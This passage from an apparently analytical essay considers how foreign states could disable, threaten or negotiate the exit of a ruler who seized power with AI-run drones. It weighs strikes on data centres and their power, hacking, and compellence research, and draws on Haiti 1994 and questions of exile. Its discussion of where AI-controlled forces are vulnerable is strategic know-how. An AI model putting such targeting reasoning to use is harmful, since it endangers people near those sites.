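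The ruler could keep copies of his software, as AWS's customers do. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Bombing a computing site would therefore be very unlikely to destroy every copy of the model. It would destroy the chips that run the model, which are expensive and hard to make, and other countries could easily stop selling them to him.

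**Computers abroad** would be out of reach unless the attacker was willing to strike another country. AWS's customers could move because the company had working data centres elsewhere and wanted to keep their business. A foreign company or government that hosted the ruler's AI could switch it off, or threaten to, so the ruler would depend on outsiders for control of his own army. He would also need cables or satellite links to reach the AI, which an enemy could cut or jam.

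**Reserve sites at home** would be safer from foreign pressure but easier to attack. The example state has two. Sites close together may fail together, as they did in the Emirates, especially if they share a power station. The biggest data centres are hard to hide, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but running an existing model takes far less equipment than developing a new one. A thousand advanced chips use a little more than a megawatt, roughly as much as a large hospital, and could fit in a basement. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres.

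Concrete would not protect a buried site's electricity supply or cooling. At Fort Tiuna, American forces destroyed what was probably the backup power for the underground bunkers, and AWS's statement lists damage to power delivery as well as to buildings. An attacker could therefore disable a buried site without reaching it, but would have to strike again whenever the ruler repaired the power lines.

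**Software on the weapons** would reduce the weakness most. Some drones in Ukraine already steer the last part of an attack without a radio link, and a robot could patrol a street or guard a door using only its onboard computer. But small computers run less capable AI. Without the computing sites, the example state's 105,000 machines might still shoot, but they would be worse at coordinating, searching the surveillance records for dissidents or adapting to an enemy's new tactics.

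Weapons that can act alone are more dangerous to the ruler if someone hostile gains control of them, so he would probably give the most freedom to machines at the border and the least to those around his residence. The machines around his residence would then depend most on the computing sites, and a strike on those sites would help a raid there the most.

A strike on the computing sites would work best just before another operation, because it could impair the machines for hours or days while troops landed or local people rose up. A strike alone would give the ruler a reason to spread his computers more widely before the next attack.

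### What hackers have been known to do

Hacking could in principle do all this without bombs, but there is little public evidence. People briefed on the Venezuelan raid told reporters that a cyber operation had temporarily cut power in parts of Caracas. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the raid used jamming and graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines, and that outsiders cannot tell what hacking added. Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, so it would have been an unusually easy target.

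RUSI thinks hacking was not decisive, because the mission depended on disabling the air defences, which the Americans could jam or bomb whether or not the power was on. Bombing is also more predictable than hacking, which is often better suited to gathering intelligence and causing confusion. A large cyberattack can also reveal the weakness it exploited, which would end the hackers' access just when the outside state most wanted to know what the surviving leaders were planning.

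Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as Russia's invasion began in February 2022. Later that year, other Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's power supply alongside missile strikes, but Ukraine's army kept fighting. No publicly known hack has taken over or shut down an entire force of drones or robots.

The example state might be more vulnerable to a cyberattack than Ukraine was, because far more of its fighting strength depends on software. Human soldiers who lose their radios can still use their judgement. But even an outside state with better AI could not be sure a cyberattack would work until it tried, so a careful government would want bombers ready in case it failed.

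### What a strike could do in the first days

The best time to attack the machines is probably soon after the coup, before the ruler has built hidden reserve sites. Suppose he begins with one computing site, whose location everyone knows, and a strike has an 80% chance of disabling it. He then builds two hidden reserve sites. If the attacker has a 60% chance of finding each reserve and an 80% chance of disabling any site it finds, its chance of disabling each reserve is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Its chance of disabling all the sites falls from 80% to 38% when he finishes the first reserve, and to 18% when he finishes the second.

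Finding the ruler, by contrast, gets easier with time. The CIA had about five months to study Maduro, who had been president for more than twelve years and lived among people it could recruit. An outside state that acted in the first week after a coup would have much less time to study the new ruler. Suppose it has a 20% chance of finding and removing him that week, and that removing him would end the regime 60% of the time because he has not yet arranged for a successor. Its overall chance of ending the regime is 12%. If waiting five months raises the chance of removing him to 70% but lets him prepare, so that his removal would end the regime only 15% of the time, the overall chance is 10.5%, and better intelligence does not quite make up for the delay.

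An early strike could succeed, though, even if the attackers did not know where the ruler was. In Benin, Nigerian pilots needed to know only which camp the plotters were using. In the example state, foreign jets could bomb the warehouses where the drones were charging or the factory that made them, while units of the old army that had not surrendered retook the capital. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes sabotage to slow a rival's AI research, but these strikes would only have to disorganise the machines long enough for people to act.

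Outside states could prepare for a raid or air strike before any coup by mapping the large data centres, power lines and drone factories of countries they worried about, much as armies already map airfields. This would be cheaper than recruiting spies in every ruler's inner circle, and the maps would stay useful whoever seized power. It might also alarm governments that were not planning such a takeover and lead them to hide their sites.

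Acting quickly is also dangerous. In the first hours, an outside state may not know who controls which machines or where the plotters are holding the elected president. A seized data centre may still be running systems for hospitals and banks. In a nuclear-armed state, a strike that misses the ruler could lead to nuclear war, so few governments would strike without very good information.

An early strike is also better because the old officials would still be available to take over. The United States could remove Maduro without sending an army of occupation because a working government remained in place. A year after an AI-enabled coup, an equally successful raid might leave only the ruler's aides and the machines.

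## Would threats alone make the ruler give way?

Almost everyone would be better off if the ruler left because he expected to lose a war than if he fought and lost it. Rulers rarely give way like this, though the generals who ran Haiti until 1994 did.

### Why removing a ruler is harder than deterring him

In 1960 Thomas Schelling distinguished threats meant to stop someone from acting from threats meant to make him act. Political scientists call the second kind "compellence". A ruler who decides not to cross a border can pretend he never meant to, but one who leaves office under threat publicly gives up all his power. He can then no longer punish anyone who breaks a promise to him, so he has to trust the people who have just threatened him to keep him safe.

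Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to the ruler of the example state, a safe exile is worth 40, and capture or death is worth nothing. The distant power orders him to leave and offers him exile. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it will attack if he refuses, and an 80% chance that an attack would succeed. His chance of keeping power if he refuses is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, so refusing is worth 36. If he fully trusts the offer of exile, he leaves. If he sees a 20% chance that someone will break the promise, exile is worth only 0.8 × 40 = 32, and he stays.

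The neighbour, with a 50% chance of victory, could not force him out by threats alone, because refusing would be worth 50 to him even if he were certain that it would attack.

Strengthening the threat can make the promise of safe exile less believable. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Suppose the distant power masses so many troops that the ruler now sees a 95% chance of attack, which leaves refusing worth only 24. If the build-up also convinces him that there is a 50% chance the distant power will kill or jail him whatever he does, exile is worth 20, so he still refuses. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* likewise argues that a state needs a reputation for restraint as well as power.

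Rulers sometimes have good reason for such doubts. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun describes how President George H. W. Bush ordered Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991. By the last days before the deadline, the White House feared he would obey, because his army would then survive to threaten his neighbours again.

### How often such threats have worked

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41%. Studies of threats to deter attacks on allies have found success rates of 50% to 59%, although Sechser warns that states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

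| Threats in Sechser's data | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| With troop movements or another show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| From a state that spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| From a state that spent less | 47 | 60% |
| From a nuclear state to a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18% |
| All others | 177 | 46% |

Only 23 of the 210 threats demanded a change of leaders, and three of those concerned officials below the head of state. Sechser does not give a separate success rate for the 23. But he lists the six times a nuclear state successfully threatened a non-nuclear one. Two of these threats removed rulers: the Trujillo family in the Dominican Republic in 1961 and the junta in Haiti.

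A show of force is associated with the largest difference in the table. It might not cause that difference, since a government that cares enough to move troops may also have chosen a demand it expects to be met.

Oddly, stronger states do worse with threats. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) attributes this to the target's concern for its reputation. A weak state that gives in once may look like an easy victim, so it resists to discourage further demands. The strong state could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but it tends to underestimate how much the target values its reputation. In October 1939 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let the Soviet Union station troops on their territory, and it annexed them the next year. Finland refused similar demands and fought. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, also by Sechser, notes that Finland lost more land than Stalin had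 first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

There is a simpler possible explanation, which is that weak states seldom threaten anyone unless they are fairly sure of success.

Haun gives a different reason for the failures. He argues that weak states resist when giving in would endanger the survival of the state or its regime. He studied 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. The United States tried threats before using force in 19 of them, and the threats failed 13 times. In February 1991 Saddam was willing to withdraw from Kuwait over three weeks, but not within 48 hours, which would have meant abandoning his heavy weapons and looking weak to Iraqis who might rebel. In March 2003 he rejected President George W. Bush's demand that he and his sons leave Iraq.

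Sechser's explanation fits small demands better than the demand to leave. A ruler who goes into exile won't face further demands about his country's trade or territory, because he no longer rules it. He has to fear for his own survival, as Haun says. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the example state's ruler is worried about future demands, an outside state can ask for less. But it can't reduce a demand that he leave office, so it has to make exile safer or better for him.

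### A ruler with nobody to restrain him

Jessica Weeks compared types of dictatorship in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). In some, powerful insiders can punish a leader for a foolish war, and civilian regimes of this kind were no more likely than democracies to start conflicts. Where one man dominates, nobody can reliably restrain or remove him. The men who reach such positions also tend to favor using force.

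Weeks studied who starts conflicts, not who defies threats, but both involve gambling with a country's safety. The example state would be an extreme case, because the ruler's ten aides might be unable to stop him even if they saw that he was about to lose everything. He would also have taken power through a coup with machines, which a cautious person would be unlikely to try.

### Haiti, September 1994

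Haiti is the clearest case of a threat that removed rulers at the last moment. Lieutenant General Raoul Cédras and other officers overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in September 1991. Foreign governments responded with sanctions, and in July 1993 Cédras agreed to step down and let Aristide return by 30 October. In early October an American ship, the USS *Harlan County*, arrived with military trainers to help carry out the agreement, but turned back because an armed crowd was waiting at the dock. Cédras stayed in power, and the tighter embargo that followed hurt ordinary Haitians while some officers profited from smuggling.

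On 31 July 1994 the UN Security Council authorised an invasion. ADST, which publishes American diplomats' recollections, calls this the first resolution to authorise force to restore democracy in a member country.

President Clinton planned to invade Haiti on 19 September. Two days earlier he sent three negotiators: former president Jimmy Carter, the retired general Colin Powell and Senator Sam Nunn. They met Cédras, other officials and Cédras's wife. Nunn later said that Carter and Powell had appealed to the Haitians' sense of honour and their duty to protect their country, according to the Carter Center's *President Carter Leads Delegation to Negotiate Peace With Haiti*.

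Clinton's deadline for the talks, noon on the 18th, passed without an agreement. That afternoon Brigadier General Philippe Biamby, the army's chief of staff, came in with the news that the invasion force was on its way. The Haitians thought the talks had been a trick to keep them occupied, and Carter believed he was about to lose the whole agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Carter brokers last-minute deal with Haiti*.

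The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 2,900 paratroopers were already in the air and that American special forces were hiding in the city, ready to pull the negotiators out by force. The two sides reached an agreement about five hours after the deadline. Émile Jonassaint, the civilian whom the army had installed as president, signed it, and the 61 planes turned back to North Carolina.

The generals got generous terms. American troops would enter unopposed, the Haitian parliament would pass an amnesty, and the generals would then resign but could stay in the country. When a reporter asked Clinton why he had agreed to this for men he blamed for 3,000 deaths, he replied that making them leave Haiti had not been the negotiators' task, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. Cédras left for Panama in October anyway. Aristide returned on 15 October under the protection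 of some 20,000 American troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Haiti*.

### What moved the generals

Three years of hardship in Haiti did not move the junta, because other people bore most of it. The generals gave in only when they expected to lose their power, and perhaps their lives, that same night to an invasion their small army had no hope of stopping.

The planes produced the agreement by proving that Clinton was serious, but they also nearly ruined it by making his negotiators look like liars. The agreement probably survived because Carter and his colleagues were still in the room, where they could answer the accusation and were themselves in danger. Clinton could also still recall the planes, which made his promise to stop credible.

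Having several people to persuade helped the negotiators. They could talk to the generals, Cédras's wife and Jonassaint, and when the generals hesitated, Jonassaint was willing to sign.

Biamby learned about the planes from a phone call and walked into a meeting. But if the example state's sensors had detected 61 approaching aircraft, its drones might have attacked them before the ruler could agree to anything. A state using this kind of pressure would have to keep its planes outside the range at which his machines would fire, and it might not know that range.

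### What automated forces would change

Automation would remove much of the leverage that threats have had in the past. The Gambia's army stood aside when foreign troops approached in 2017, but the ruler of the example state has no soldiers who could do the same. Strikes and protests would also trouble him less, since machines can guard the streets however many people are angry. He would still need his thousand or so technicians, who might stop work if they expected him to fall.

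The Carnegie Endowment (2003) observed that foreign threats often strengthen dictators, who can pose as defenders of the nation and call their opponents traitors. A ruler who doesn't depend on popular support would gain little from this.

The ruler might give in more readily to small demands. Haun points out that a concession can reveal weakness and set off a coup or revolt. Machines that obey only the ruler will not overthrow him for lowering a tariff or releasing prisoners. But he would probably resist any demand to hand over drones or close a computing site, because they keep him in power.

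Negotiating the ruler's departure would be simpler in some ways, because he alone decides and no junta has to stay united behind a deal. When a normal dictator leaves, he abandons thousands of officers and officials who may face revenge, so they may try to stop him. This ruler would have only ten aides to take along or betray. Protecting all eleven households would be cheap, even for decades. But if he is stubborn or deluded, nobody else can sign an agreement.

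A ruler who left might also keep control of the machines. Cédras could not command Haiti's army from Panama, but this ruler could take a secret password abroad and use it to restart the drones a year later. The new government would therefore want foreign engineers to disable the machines before he left, but he would want to be safely abroad before they did.

They could do it in stages. The ruler might send his family out, then let foreign troops disable the machines one province at a time, and keep the guards around his own residence until his plane was ready. Haun recommends carrying out agreements step by step for a similar reason, because each side still has something to lose if it cheats.

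### The population as hostage

The ruler's best answer to a threat might be to threaten his own people. He could cut off water or electricity to a city, or tell outside states that his drones will fire on crowds if foreign aircraft cross the border.

Earlier rulers have used civilians in this way, but they needed many helpers. In 1990 Saddam Hussein held hundreds of foreigners, some of them at sites he expected the United States to bomb, and released them before the war. In 1999 Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo, most of them after NATO began bombing. The expulsions took thousands of soldiers and police officers, some of whom could have refused or later testified against their commanders. Drones would not refuse or testify, though their records might serve as evidence if anyone recovered them.

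This threat works best against the governments that care most about the population, so it could deter well-meaning states without deterring greedy ones. A neighbour that wants to help ten million people has to consider whether an attack would get many of them killed, while a government that only wants the country's mines can ignore that risk.

Carrying out a threatened massacre would make little sense for the ruler. It would destroy his bargaining position, bring in countries that had stayed out, and end any chance of a comfortable exile. While he still needs workers, it would also damage his own state. Outside states might conclude that he was bluffing, but acting on that belief would risk other people's lives. He could make the threat more believable by programming the machines to act automatically, but they might then carry out a massacre by mistake.

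### Blockades, limited strikes and offers of exile

Outside states could put pressure on him in several ways short of an invasion.

| | Blockade | Limited strikes | Exile offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes for the ruler | Cuts off parts, fuel and income | Destroys machines and computing sites | Gives him somewhere safe to go |
| Who else bears the cost | The whole population | People near the targets | Victims who wanted a trial |
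| Likely time needed | Months or years | Days or weeks | Days, once he is willing |
| Main weakness | He needs very few goods | He may decide he will die anyway | He may not believe it |

A blockade is milder than bombing but is still a military threat, because it works only if the blockading force is ready to fire on ships that refuse to stop. It would be a poor way to put pressure on this regime, because the rest of the population would go hungry long before the ruler and the people around him. Ten million people eating half a kilogram of grain a day need 5,000 tonnes daily. The ruler, his aides, the technicians and their families might number 5,000, and they would need only 2.5 tonnes a day, or about one lorry-load a week.

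Cutting off spare parts is more promising, but he would need few of them unless he were fighting. If a fifth of his 100,000 drones wore out each year and each replacement needed two kilograms of imported parts, he would need 40 tonnes a year, or about two shipping containers, which smugglers could bring in. If he were fighting at Ukraine's rate and needed 1.4 million drones a year, he would have to import 2,800 tonnes, or well over a hundred containers. So a blockade would hurt him much more if fighting were also using up his drones.

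Limited strikes would put more direct pressure on the ruler than they did on earlier dictators. In 1999 President Slobodan Milošević of Serbia gave up Kosovo after 78 days of NATO bombing. Haun explains that he did so when the expected economic damage outweighed the political value of keeping it. He remained president for another year. Economic damage might matter less to a ruler who needs few taxpayers, but every drone or robot he loses weakens his hold on the country. He would also know that more strikes could follow.

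The attacker would have to say in advance that it would stop if the ruler agreed to talk, and then do so. It would also have to leave him able to order his machines to stand down. A strike that killed him or cut off his communications would end the negotiation.

An offer of exile is the least demanding option, but on its own it gives the ruler no reason to leave. In the earlier calculation, exile is worth 40 to him and staying is worth 100, so he would accept only if something else had already made his position dangerous. It is probably sensible to arrange the exile first, with a named country and written terms, and then make the threat. In Haiti the terms were still unsettled when the planes took off, and the agreement nearly failed.

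### How prosecution makes exile harder to believe

Any ruler considering an offer of exile will have heard of Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia. He accepted exile in Nigeria in August 2003, after an international court had charged him with crimes in Sierra Leone's civil war. Nigeria gave him up in 2006 when Liberia's new president asked for his return, and he is serving a 50-year sentence.

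The International Criminal Court has made this problem more widespread. More than a hundred countries have a duty to arrest anyone under its arrest warrants, including heads of state, and no government can promise that its successors will ignore that duty. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found in 2018 that since the late 1990s, leaders responsible for atrocities have been much less likely to go into exile than other leaders. Before then, the two groups were about equally likely to do so.

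National prosecutors can cause the same difficulty. In November 2025 Nicolás Maduro reportedly told President Trump that he would leave Venezuela if he and his family received full legal amnesty, and Trump refused most of his terms. Six weeks later American troops took Maduro to New York to stand trial. Another ruler might conclude that Maduro should have accepted less, or that the United States would have come for him wherever he went.

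The UN Security Council can suspend an International Criminal Court case for a year at a time, but any permanent member can block the renewal. A ruler would have more trust in a host that is outside the court and strong enough to refuse all demands to hand him over, such as Russia, which took in Bashar al-Assad of Syria in December 2024. Few countries meet both conditions, and those that do might ask for something in return, such as his software.

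Prosecution also has benefits beyond a single negotiation, since the prospect of a trial might discourage some people from attempting an AI-enabled coup, and victims have a strong claim to one. Justice and exile conflict least just after a coup, when the ruler may have killed few people and an amnesty would cover less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* says that reversing a coup often takes quick and decisive action. In the first days, the ruler may also be unsure whether his machines will work, and a safe way out would be worth more to him then than a year later.
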